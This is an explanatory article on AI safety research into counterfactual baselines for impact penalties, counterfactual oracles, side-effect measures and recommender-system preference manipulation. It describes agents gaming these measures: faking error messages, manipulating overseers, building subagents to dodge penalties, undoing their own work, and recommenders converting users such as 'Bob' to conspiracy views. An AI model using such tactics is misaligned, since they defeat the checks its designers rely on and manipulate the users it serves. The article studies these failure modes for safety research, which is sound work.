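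Even if Ruth never restarts the machine, she will notice that it failed. She might ring the supplier, complain to a colleague and catalogue a few boxes by hand. None of this happens when the agent starts, so the two sets of worlds differ just because it is running. The agent could reduce the difference by displaying a false error message so that Ruth rings the supplier anyway. Arbital describes an extreme version of this incentive, in which an AI alters its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done had it taken the null action.

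Armstrong and Levinstein therefore confine the AI to a sealed box so that people can't see whether it is active. Any visible effect then comes from the AI's decisions, not from its existence. Designers usually propose boxes for a different purpose, to keep an AI from affecting the outside world. The box should also discourage restarts, because Ruth doesn't know that there is anything to restart.

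But she wants a catalogue, and when one comes out of the box, she learns that the agent switched on. Armstrong and Levinstein think people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done anything, which could affect economic policy and AI development. In that case no value of $\mu$ would be safe, because the agent must either do nothing or have a large impact.

One proposed answer is to exempt the AI's output from the penalty. If the AI doesn't start, a second system emits a random message, and the penalty compares only worlds in which the same message came out. This blocks other routes of influence, but the message itself can still be dangerous.

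Another answer is to put a chatbot or a person in the box to write a sensible message if the AI doesn't start. A coherent message is then no evidence that the AI is running. But this changes the baseline again. "The agent never started" now means that a chatbot answered in its place, so the best way for the agent to have a low impact is to imitate the chatbot perfectly.

To let the AI do more than imitate a world where it failed to start, the penalty can be limited to worlds that share a particular result. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice replaces its recommendation if it fails to start. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The penalty compares worlds where the AI picked the best stock with worlds where the random choice did, which has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The AI can therefore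 give excellent advice, provided that the world afterwards looks like one where a random choice happened to pick the best stock.

### The world where nobody built it

A failed start leaves in place everything that people did to prepare for the agent. The never-built baseline removes all that as well.

| Baseline | What has already happened | What people do next |
|---|---|---|
| Failed start that people notice | The company has paid for the machine and hired Ruth | They doubt their estimates, look for a fault and try again |
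| Failed start in a sealed box | The same | They carry on as if the machine might be running, and wait for its output |
| Nobody built the agent | The company has spent the money on something else, perhaps a rival system or more clerks | They expect nothing from this machine and have nothing to restart |

The failed start is the fairer comparison for a penalty on impact. The agent didn't decide to spend the company's money, but measuring the penalty from the never-built world would penalize it for that spending from its first moment. The drawback is that the penalty doesn't count harm done by the project, such as putting clerks out of work before the machine arrived, because that harm is in both sets of worlds.

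The never-built world is also harder to define, because no single event with a known probability, such as a blocked signal, separates it from ours. An AI might have trouble predicting it, too. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a predictor that takes account of its own existence might model only pasts that end with somebody creating it.

Later descriptions of the method tend to blur these differences. Naiff and Goel classify the failed start as "initial inaction", together with a running agent that outputs an empty string. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that the baselines in this literature, including Armstrong and Levinstein's, often correspond to an agent that takes no action. These cases may well be equivalent in a model with no people in it, but they differ in Ruth's office, because she knows that a machine that outputs an empty string is on.

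### An oracle that loses an answer

A random failure can also remove a single output instead of the whole agent. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to an *oracle*, an AI that can only answer questions. If investors trust an oracle's prediction that a share price will fall, they sell and the price falls. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can therefore choose self-fulfilling answers, or use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it.

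Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. With a small probability there is an *erasure*, $E$: an automated system hides the answer, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read what it wrote. For a quantity $F$ and an answer $o$, the reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not. (This $R$ is a reward, not the earlier penalty.) $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the best answer on average is the true expected value. One example is $-(F-o)^2$. Since only erasures count, the best answer is $E(F\mid E)$, the value to expect if nobody reads it.

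Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns $4.2+3.6=7.8$ when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that were erased before anyone read them, but not for those that people read. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on the predictions people read would instead settle on 10.5 for this company, because $4.2+0.6\times 10.5=10.5$.

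The erasure is a random event that the oracle can't affect, so conditioning on it gives the same result as intervening to cause it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) therefore draws the design as a causal diagram with two worlds, the actual one and one where no one reads the answer. The oracle plans as if a rare event were certain, like the shutdown agents that made bad bets, but it can bet only through its answers.

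People can spoil this baseline as Ruth spoiled the other, by trying again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle would anticipate this and predict what happens once people have read the second oracle's answer. In their company example, the second oracle, which is last in line, predicts 6, and when people read that, the company earns 7.8. So the first oracle predicts 7.8. With two backups it predicts 8.88, and as more are added its prediction approaches 10.5, the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was meant to prevent.

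This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a commenter imagines several groups that each build an oracle to predict the stock market. Unless the groups all erase their oracles' answers at the same times, each oracle learns from episodes in which people read the other oracles' predictions.

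In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) moves the erasure into the oracle's planning. The oracle chooses the best answer for an imagined world where people always see a blank screen, then displays that answer in the real world. People therefore see every answer, but the oracle never observes how they react to a blank screen. Holtman suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, which told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would. He repeats the warning about second oracles, since people who routinely saw a blank screen might well consult one.

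A world where people always ignore the oracle is also odd. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers asking a model to predict a world in which nobody sees its predictions, and points out that people are unlikely to ignore a powerful predictor. If they do ignore it, something strange is more likely to be going on in that world, and the model's predictions may reflect that. Occasional erasures are less suspicious because people know that the system sometimes withholds an answer.

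*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) tries to avoid relying on an unread answer. It requires a predictor's output to stay the same when the consequences of deploying it are swapped for others that are indistinguishable under the predictor's prior. The swaps must preserve the logic of the whole world, and the requirement makes sense only if all else is equal.

An erasure removes one answer, but the people who asked the question still own an oracle and have arranged their affairs around it. What they do next helps determine the correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is useful only if people actually test the treatment when there is an erasure.

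Suppose Ruth's company dismissed its sales analyst when it bought an oracle, and now asks how much it will lose next quarter. If there is an erasure, nobody warns the managers and the company loses 10, so the oracle predicts 10. If the company had never bought an oracle, the analyst would have noticed the problem and kept the loss to 5. Both figures describe what would have happened without the oracle's advice, but the higher one includes the effect of having relied on the oracle.

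## A year with an assistant: the moment at which the baseline is fixed

The moment of removal matters as much for a person's wishes as for the losses of the company that dismissed its analyst, because the longer an agent has advised someone, the more of their present opinion may come from its advice.

Take Alice again, this time with an assistant that advises her about money. On 1 January she thinks that 20% of her savings belongs in shares, or 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each month's advice raises that figure by 0.05. In June she pays off her mortgage and feels able to take more risk, which adds 0.10 and would have done so without any advice. At the end of December her view is

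$$0.20+0.10+12\times 0.05=0.90.$$

She then receives a bonus of 10,000, and the assistant must divide it between shares and cash as she would have wanted without the assistant.

### Three Alices in December

Three ways to fix the date come from research on *side effects*, the unnecessary changes an agent makes while doing its job. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write $s_t$ for the state of the world at step $t$ and define three baseline states:

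- The *starting-state* baseline, $s_0$, is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *initial-inaction* baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began. (The noisy wire gives the same timing, except that the agent never runs.)
- The *stepwise-inaction* baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the world as it would be now if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

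With steps of one month, these give three different Alices.

| Baseline | Whose view it is | View | Bonus put into shares | Shift counted as the assistant's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Alice on 1 January | 0.20 | 2,000 | 0.70 |
| Initial inaction | Alice after a year without advice | 0.30 | 3,000 | 0.60 |
| Stepwise inaction | Alice at the end of November, left alone for December | 0.85 | 8,500 | 0.05 |

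The starting-state baseline wrongly attributes the effect of the mortgage to the assistant. The stepwise baseline leaves out only December's advice and counts the other eleven months of influence as Alice's own view. The 0.05 also depends on the length of a step. If the assistant advises her a little every day and a step is one day, the stepwise figure is about 0.898, almost the same as her current view.

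This also gives an assistant that plans ahead a reason to influence her. January's advice can't change January's stepwise baseline, but it raises the baseline for every later month. If shares are easier to manage than cash, the assistant gains by moving her towards shares early. In the terms used for the toy robots, a goal read from the stepwise baseline is riggable, but the other two baselines don't depend on what the assistant does.

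There is still a case for trusting Alice's present judgment. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which introduced the stepwise baseline, links each choice of when to fix the baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had already arranged things as they wanted. Initial inaction assumes that processes already under way would have brought about what they wanted, and stepwise inaction assumes that people keep readjusting in response to the agent. If they do, Alice has had a year to question the advice, and her present view may simply reflect what she has learned. The assumption fails if the advice has also changed how she judges advice, as happened when the other assistant soothed her about her diet.

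### Sushi, a vase and an open door

Krakovna and colleagues used these baselines as Armstrong and Levinstein used theirs, in a penalty on impact. The agent's total reward at each step is

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the task reward, $\beta$ is the penalty's weight and $d$ is the distance from the baseline state $s'$. One of their measures, *relative reachability*, averages over all possible states how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline state.

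The starting-state baseline can produce *interference*, in which the agent prevents changes that have nothing to do with it. In a small grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal square. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a penalty for departing from the starting state gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with different penalties and scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant interference. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With the relative reachability penalty, the score was 0 under the starting-state baseline and close to 1 under both inaction baselines.

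Alice's mortgage corresponds to the sushi. If the designer penalises the assistant for any distance between her view and 0.20, the assistant receives a penalty of 0.10 when she changes her mind on her own in June, and it can avoid that penalty by talking her out of taking more risk.

Initial inaction removes this incentive but can cause *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work. In a second grid world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure at every later step. With some versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. The agent without a penalty scored 0.98 here, so the penalty caused the failure. No penalty that used the stepwise baseline had this effect, because each change counts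 only once, when the agent earns its reward for making it.

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty at the end of every month equal to the gap between Alice's view and the baseline. Under initial inaction, the gap grows from 0.05 in January to 0.60 in December, and the penalties total 3.9. January's advice contributes 0.6 of that because it remains part of her view in all twelve months. Under stepwise inaction, the penalty is 0.05 each month, or 0.6 for the year. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline partly for this reason and partly because an agent that does nothing then receives no penalty.

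Under initial inaction, the assistant can also reduce its December penalty by arguing Alice back down from 0.90 to 0.30. If she hired it to teach her about investing, this undoes the teaching she paid for. If it manipulated her, some correction seems right, but persuading her a second time is a strange way to restore her own opinion. She may also have signed a lease because of the returns she expects. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm because people have made decisions that rely on them.

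The stepwise baseline can miss *delayed effects*. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing at the last step wouldn't have saved it. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, in which the agent predicts what would happen if it did nothing for many further steps, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. The vase then counts against the agent as soon as the agent drops it.

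Rollouts detect delayed effects, but they give the agent no reason to stop one it has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an agent that has to go to the shop. It must open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Under initial inaction, the door would have stayed shut and the vase would have survived, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

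For this reason the paper recommends initial inaction, although four of its five authors had proposed a stepwise baseline two years earlier. The same choice arises if Alice's assistant subscribes her in January to a newsletter that promotes shares. With a rollout, the assistant is penalized immediately for the newsletter's predicted effect on her. From February, "Alice left alone from today" still receives the newsletter every month, so the assistant has no reason to cancel the subscription. It would even be penalized again for cancelling if the measure counts every departure from the default.

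Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish good offsetting from bad. Closing the door is good offsetting because it undoes something the agent did only as a means to its task, while breaking the rescued vase is bad because it undoes the task's purpose. They point out that the existing baselines either allow both or prevent both.

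Krakovna and colleagues propose allowing offsetting and rewarding the agent for every step at which the task remains done, so it loses reward if it puts the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm, many tasks have no distinct moment of completion, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down. Advising Alice has no end point, so it isn't clear what "done" would mean.

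One compromise, suggested in an online discussion, restarts the initial-inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward for its task. This works for an agent that rescues a vase and then moves on. But if Alice's assistant earns a reward each time she approves its monthly advice, the baseline restarts every month and includes all the influence she has approved. This makes it nearly the same as the stepwise baseline.

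### Letting go of the wheel

A stepwise comparison also depends on what happens when a working agent suddenly stops. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes the opposite problem. With rollouts, the agent may be penalized every time it turns the wheel to stay on the road, because each turn prevents a crash that would have happened by default.

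The initial inaction baseline compares the agent with a driver who never left the garage. That driver doesn't crash or spill any coffee, so the spilled coffee counts as a side effect. This works only if the journey started in the garage. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving, and then doing nothing from the start also leads to a crash.

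By December, Alice's assistant is in much the same position as the driver. Suppose it has paid her bills all year. If it then does nothing for the month, the payments stop, and a frightened Alice may decide to move all her money into cash. The stepwise figure of 0.85 assumed that she wouldn't react at all. If the designer uses the stepwise baseline for a penalty, the assistant could also carelessly damage her credit record and incur little or no penalty, since a month of missed payments would have damaged it anyway.

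Setting the baseline in January avoids the sudden silence, but similar problems can remain. If the assistant replaced a human adviser, a baseline in which it does nothing from January onward leaves her with no adviser all year. The adviser would have kept the job only if nobody had built or bought the assistant.

A designer can avoid the crash by comparing the agent's action with a world in which nothing happens. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does this in the low-impact term of its design for agents that accept correction. In the one-round version, an assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. The low-impact term compares the result with that of a "symbolic inaction", $a_\varnothing$, which by definition leaves the state unchanged. The assistant can't choose $a_\varnothing$, because it is used only to calculate the penalty.

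This is closer to holding the world still than to having the agent do nothing. It is a starting-state baseline that resets to the present at each step, and it can cause the same interference if other things change during a step. In June it would count Alice's relief about her mortgage as 0.10 of impact.

Nayebi uses other comparisons elsewhere in the same design. The version with many rounds includes a real "no-op" among the assistant's actions, written with the same symbol, and permits a move only if it isn't expected to reduce human control more than the no-op would. The measure of net benefit to people subtracts what they would get from an assistant that was off in every round, evaluated in the starting state. These comparisons don't contradict each other, because they serve different purposes, but "compared with inaction" means something different in each.

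### An assistant that stays silent and sends another

Armstrong (2020) found a more general way for an agent to avoid the stepwise baseline's penalty. In a world without chance events, if the agent does nothing, the actual state is the same as the stepwise baseline, so the penalty is zero under any measure of distance. The agent can therefore build a second machine, or *subagent*, and then do nothing while the subagent pursues the goal without restraint. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty.

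*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong's longer post, shows how to avoid even that. A robot in a grid world earns a reward when any robot steps on a blue button, and its penalty depends on changes in how quickly it could reach a red one. The robot programs a subagent to do nothing for two turns and then act freely. During those two turns the subagent can't get in the way, so the robot could reach the red button as quickly as before, and it incurs no penalty for switching the subagent on.

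In Alice's case, the assistant could spend January setting up a second chatbot and then say nothing for the rest of the year. The chatbot moves her view by 0.05 a month. Each month the designer compares the assistant's actual silence with a baseline in which it is also silent and finds no difference, so at the end of December the stepwise baseline is 0.90 and all of her present view counts as her own. A newsletter could have the same effect as the chatbot. Armstrong makes a similar point with a boulder, which can roll onto the blue button even though it makes no choices.

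The initial-inaction baseline is much harder to evade this way because it doesn't include the second chatbot, just as it doesn't include a backup built after the start signal arrives. Alice's unassisted view is still 0.30, and a penalty on changes to her view applies whichever system caused them. A penalty on the assistant's *ability* to influence her would be weaker. Armstrong shows that a subagent can acquire abilities the penalty would have stopped the agent from acquiring, as long as the subagent doesn't use them to change the quantities the designer measures.

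There is disagreement about whether rollouts fix the stepwise baseline. A commenter on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argued that the problem is just another delayed effect. The designer could, for example, include a goal of reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. A rollout would then show the subagent achieving that goal, and the agent would be penalised for creating it. Armstrong answered that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which may be impossible. The commenter replied that the designer only needs to recognise the starting state.

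Armstrong's other answer seems stronger. To deter the agent, the penalty for creating a subagent must exceed the penalty for doing the job honestly. An agent that builds a subagent incurs only one penalty, while an honest agent incurs one for every useful action. If the designer sets the penalty low enough to permit useful work, building a subagent may be the way to do it with the smallest penalty.

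An agent can also manipulate the comparison by restricting itself. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, also from 2020, Armstrong describes a robot that can reach a blue button by walking 8 squares or taking a 46-square detour. The direct route passes near a red button, and the robot incurs a penalty for becoming more able to reach that button. If it can easily block itself from turning south for a while, it does so and takes the direct route with no further penalty. It gives up nothing it wanted, because it never intended to turn south. Armstrong argues that all three timings can lead to this, because the penalty depends on what the agent *could* do and the agent can change that in advance.

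### Whether any baseline is natural

The driver in the garage comes from an online exchange between two people. One accepted the faults of the stepwise version but thought that inaction was still the natural comparison. The other asked when the inaction should begin. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, usually divides experience into episodes with a clear start, but human lives don't come in episodes. And if the baseline assumes that every other driver stayed at home, its roads are always empty, and each of us constantly suffers the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour. The second person suspected that no natural baseline exists, because baselines are counterfactuals, which are hard.

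The sceptic preferred to use what a person had expected the agent to do as the baseline instead. The defender of inaction objected that this is also a counterfactual, and hard to obtain from people. Someone surprised by another person's behaviour may also feel that they should have expected it, so even their own expectation is unclear. The sceptic largely agreed, but had meant the idea to explain what feels like an impact to people, not as something to implement in code.

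A more modest defence of inaction is that the baseline only has to filter out events the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reward an agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. On its own, this reward would lead the agent to take food away from someone eating it, because a future task might need the food. They therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy since the start, and give no credit for tasks the imaginary agent couldn't complete. The default policy doesn't have to be safe or sensible to serve this purpose, and they prove that it removes the incentive to interfere in a world without chance events. They say the choice of policy may not be obvious and leave it to later work.

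This is a good answer to the complaint that inaction is sometimes bad. It doesn't settle when to fix the baseline, because the effects attributed to the assistant depend on that choice. The assistant has moved Alice's view by 0.60 since January but by 0.05 since November. A designer who only wants to penalise manipulation could still use a rough baseline, because a shift of either 0.60 or 0.70 is large.

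Deciding what to do with the bonus is harder. The assistant has to put either 2,000 or 3,000 into shares, and it has little evidence about the second figure, because all its records describe an Alice who was already taking its advice. The default also now determines what the assistant does, not just which effects it is penalised for. Perhaps the unassisted Alice would have stayed at 0.30 only because she believed a false rumour that the government was about to tax share accounts. In a penalty on side effects, the rumour is just something the assistant didn't cause. But if the assistant must do what that Alice would have wanted, it has to invest the real Alice's money as though the rumour were true.

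## Recommender systems and chatbots: no record of an uninfluenced user

Alice's unassisted view could be set at 0.30 because her example was invented. Nobody has such a figure for the real users of a *recommender system*, the software that chooses which posts, videos or products a person sees. By the time a company has enough data to predict what someone wants, its system has been choosing what they see for months or years, so the data contain no record of that person without the system's influence.

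Carroll and colleagues ask what an agent's influence on a person should be measured against, and they answer using a model called a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. At step $t$, the outside world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a *cognitive state* $\theta_t$, which includes everything that affects how they judge the agent's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and moods. The agent's action $a_t$ helps determine both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so an action that is good by a person's standards today can be bad by their standards tomorrow.

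The *natural reward evolution* is the probability distribution over the person's successive cognitive states under their inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$,

$$P(\theta_0,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. A policy influences the person if it produces any other distribution. Intention plays no part in this definition. An agent that acts at random influences its user if the user's preferences then develop differently from how they would have developed under inaction.

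### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it then does nothing for a step, he changes back. Before he is converted, Bob values the system doing nothing at 10 and showing him conspiracy theories at −100. While he is a conspiracy theorist, he values the system doing nothing at −100 and showing him the theories at 100.

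Recommender systems usually earn reward from clicks, so Bob's preferences at each step determine the reward for that step. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time earns $-100+100+100=100$, while doing nothing earns 30. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though he objects at the start.

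If the system asks Bob to rate everything only at the end, a single step is enough, because the converted Bob gives 100 to the action that converted him. Carroll and colleagues suggest that chatbots are usually trained on human ratings in a similar way, since people judge an answer after reading it.

They compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose standards count at each step. Three of the eight depend on the inaction policy.

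*Natural shifts reward* judges each step by the standards the person would have had at that step under inaction:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{\theta}P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Under inaction Bob stays unconverted, so each conspiracy video lowers the score by 100 and the system shows him none. The objective works less well for Derek, an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but never starts on his own. If an assistant encourages him, he becomes one, finds that he hates it, and rates each further step at −10. Under inaction he would still want to be a poet, so the objective keeps using the preferences he would have if he had never tried it, and the assistant keeps him writing.

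*Constrained real-time reward* uses the person's actual standards and permits only policies under which their cognitive states develop exactly as they would under inaction. This protects Derek, but it also rules out nearly every other policy, and in most of the paper's examples only inaction remains.

The third notion, *ParetoUD*, first applies their requirement that a policy be no worse than inaction by any reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be improved by one of those reward functions without becoming worse by another. It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all rate staying undecided as the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. For Bob, though, only inaction passes, because his unconverted self rates showing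 him any conspiracy video as worse than inaction. Carroll and colleagues say that if no useful action passes, designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

The other five notions avoid the inaction policy but have other problems. Judging by Bob's current or final standards leads to his conversion, as above. Judging by his initial standards would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one. Looking only one step ahead can favour clickbait, which is rewarded immediately but loses the user's trust later. The last notion uses a single "privileged" reward function, so somebody has to know which function to choose.

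The notions that do use the inaction policy protect Bob only because his default happens to contain no conspiracy theories. Suppose the designer instead took the existing feed as the default, and that feed showed Bob conspiracy theories at every step. With the same formulas and three steps, constrained real-time reward requires the system to convert Bob, since he would have been converted anyway, and then to keep showing him the videos. Under natural shifts reward, the system withholds the videos for one step and then shows them. ParetoUD, the most cautious of the eight notions, permits only the manipulative default itself, because the converted Bob values it at 300 and no other policy gives him as much.

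### Diana on the couch

Bob's numbers also fit a case in which the influence looks welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. When tired, she assigns −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. A nudge energises her, and she then assigns 100 to further nudges and −100 to being left alone. She wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired, even though she knows she won't want it then.

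Many people would trust the unconverted Bob over the converted one, and the energised Diana over the tired one. Carroll and colleagues point out that no rule based only on the numbers can satisfy both intuitions, since the two cases are mathematically identical. They don't insist that nudging Diana is right, because it may be paternalistic and she may have good reason to want to be left alone. They accept that a fuller model could in principle record what makes the cases different, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people in practice.

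The three notions that depend on inaction all favour leaving Bob and Diana alone. But for Diana, the "natural" course of events is an evening of scrolling. If another company's recommender chooses what she sees, the trainer's inaction leaves her under that system's influence.

### What a feed does when it does nothing

Unlike a trainer, who can keep quiet, a recommender has to show something. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, the system must show either news or clickbait. They treat news as the default because a recommender based on upvotes, such as Reddit's, would probably show it, but they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". With news as the default, constrained real-time reward forbids clickbait, which makes users disillusioned, but if clickbait were the default, the same constraint would forbid any feed that didn't make them disillusioned.

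Researchers who study *algorithmic amplification*, how much a platform's software increases the reach of some content, need a neutral comparison for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues report that researchers perhaps most often use a feed that shows the newest posts first, and that others have used a different recommender, random items or no platform at all. Each would give Bob a different natural evolution.

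Showing an empty page is the closest a recommender can come to a null action. If Bob saw one, he would probably assume the app had broken and open another, whose recommender would then shape what he believes.

Sorting a feed by date removes the ranking but keeps the list of accounts the user follows, and the old algorithm may have suggested many of them. It also gives the most space to whoever posts most often. If every feed worked this way, publishers would presumably post more, so a date-ordered feed built from today's posts isn't quite what people would see on a platform that had never ranked anything.

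Random items sound more neutral, but they make Bob's natural preferences depend on the contents of the platform's library. Suppose a share $p$ of the items are conspiracy theories and Bob sees one random item at each step. In the model he is then converted with probability $p$ at every step after the first. Natural shifts reward values showing him a conspiracy theory at

$$-100(1-p)+100p=-100+200p,$$

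and withholding it at

$$10(1-p)-100p=10-110p.$$

The first value is larger whenever $p$ is above $11/31$, or about 35%. If conspiracy theories made up 40% of the library, a system that followed Bob's "natural" preferences would show him nothing else after the first step. The library also depends on the recommender, because people make more of whatever gets views.

With no platform at all, Bob might read a newspaper or spend more time with his brother-in-law. The preferences he would develop also depend on whether the platform has disappeared only for him or for his friends too.

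### Estimating what users would have become

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Carroll and three coauthors, uses the random feed as its standard of non-influence. Ideally, they say, a natural preference shift is one that would occur if the user were "omniscient" and had full control over how their own preferences developed, with access to all content and the ability to take it in. No such users exist, so there is no data on them. Random selection takes the choice of content away from the recommender, so the researchers describe it as an approximation to having no recommender. Under the later paper's definition, however, an agent that chooses at random may well count as influencing its users.

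The paper lists two kinds of "safe shifts", which the researchers trust not to be especially harmful: natural shifts and no change from the user's initial preferences. It doesn't claim that natural shifts are good. Any policy that takes users far from both deserves a closer look, though it may turn out to be harmless.

To measure the distance, the researchers represent a user's preferences and each item of content as vectors, $u$ and $x$, and treat the value of an item to the user as $u\cdot x$. They compare the value of the chosen items under the user's actual preferences with their value under the safe ones:

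$$D=\sum_t E\big[x_t\cdot u_t-x_t\cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big].$$

$D$ is large if a recommender changes its users' preferences and then satisfies the new preferences with items the users would have cared little about without its influence.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check an estimate. Preferences were directions on a circle, and all the users began near 130°. Users tended to choose items that matched their preferences, and over time they adopted preferences that the feed seemed likely to satisfy. Users with preferences near 80° or 270° chose more predictably, so a recommender could score higher by shifting users' preferences there. The next table gives total scores for three recommenders, calculated from the simulated users' true preferences.

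| Recommender | Value by actual preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans for the long term, with all three values in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term planner satisfied its users best by shifting their preferences towards ones that were easy to satisfy. Its choices had negative value when judged by the preferences users would have had with a random feed. Adding the two safe comparisons to the objective corrected this but reduced actual engagement by about 30%. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so these figures don't indicate how common manipulation is in real feeds. With random selection, preferences stayed more spread out but drifted towards the region opposite the one the other recommenders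 favoured.

A company would have to estimate the natural preferences from its records. To imitate this, the researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 of 10,000 simulated histories of feeds and choices, each ten steps long. The histories did not include the users' preferences, so the network had to infer them from choices, using a rule the researchers assumed for how preferences lead to choices. It predicted fairly well how the whole group's preferences would drift under a random feed, although its training data contained no random feeds.

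The network was less accurate on the recommender that mattered most, the long-term planner without a penalty. It estimated that planner's value by natural preferences at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised planner above the unpenalised one, and a penalised planner trained entirely on the network's predictions did nearly as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves. An estimate of this quality could help a company choose between two recommenders, but it would be a poor guide to what any particular user would have wanted, and with real users nobody could discover that it had the wrong sign.

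The paper's appendix also notes that users "have already been biased by the previous policies" by the time anyone collects the data. If a feed has already pushed people to an extreme, predicting what happens to them from now on will miss the harm already done. The paper therefore adds two networks to estimate the alternative past, one for a user's early preferences and one for how these would have developed under a different recommender. No user in the data has two histories, so the second network is trained to reconstruct histories that really happened.

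Even if both networks worked perfectly, they could recover a user's preferences only as far back as the first recorded visit. Someone who joins a video platform at 19 has probably spent years on others, whose systems helped form those "initial" preferences.

### Leaving alone or leaving together

If the records include no uninfluenced user, a designer might ask people to imagine being without the platform. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did this with more than 1,000 students at American colleges, using real money. The researchers asked, for example, how much a student would need to be paid to switch off an Instagram account for four weeks. They would later draw a price at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept, so a student gained nothing by exaggerating.

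The students valued three kinds of absence. In the first, only the student left. In the second, the student decided whether to leave, knowing that every other participant at their university would also be offered money to leave. In the third, all the participants, including the student, left together.

| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 to accept | Wants $47 to accept |
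| The student, while others are also offered money to leave | Wants $39 to accept | Wants $37 to accept |
| All participants together | Would pay $24 for it | Would pay $6 for it |

An assistant deciding whether the average TikTok user would rather be without TikTok would get opposite answers from the first and last rows. A user who deletes her account while her friends keep theirs is left out of their conversations, but she misses less if everyone leaves. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished for a joint deactivation why they stayed, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76% of these Instagram users and 40% of the TikTok users.

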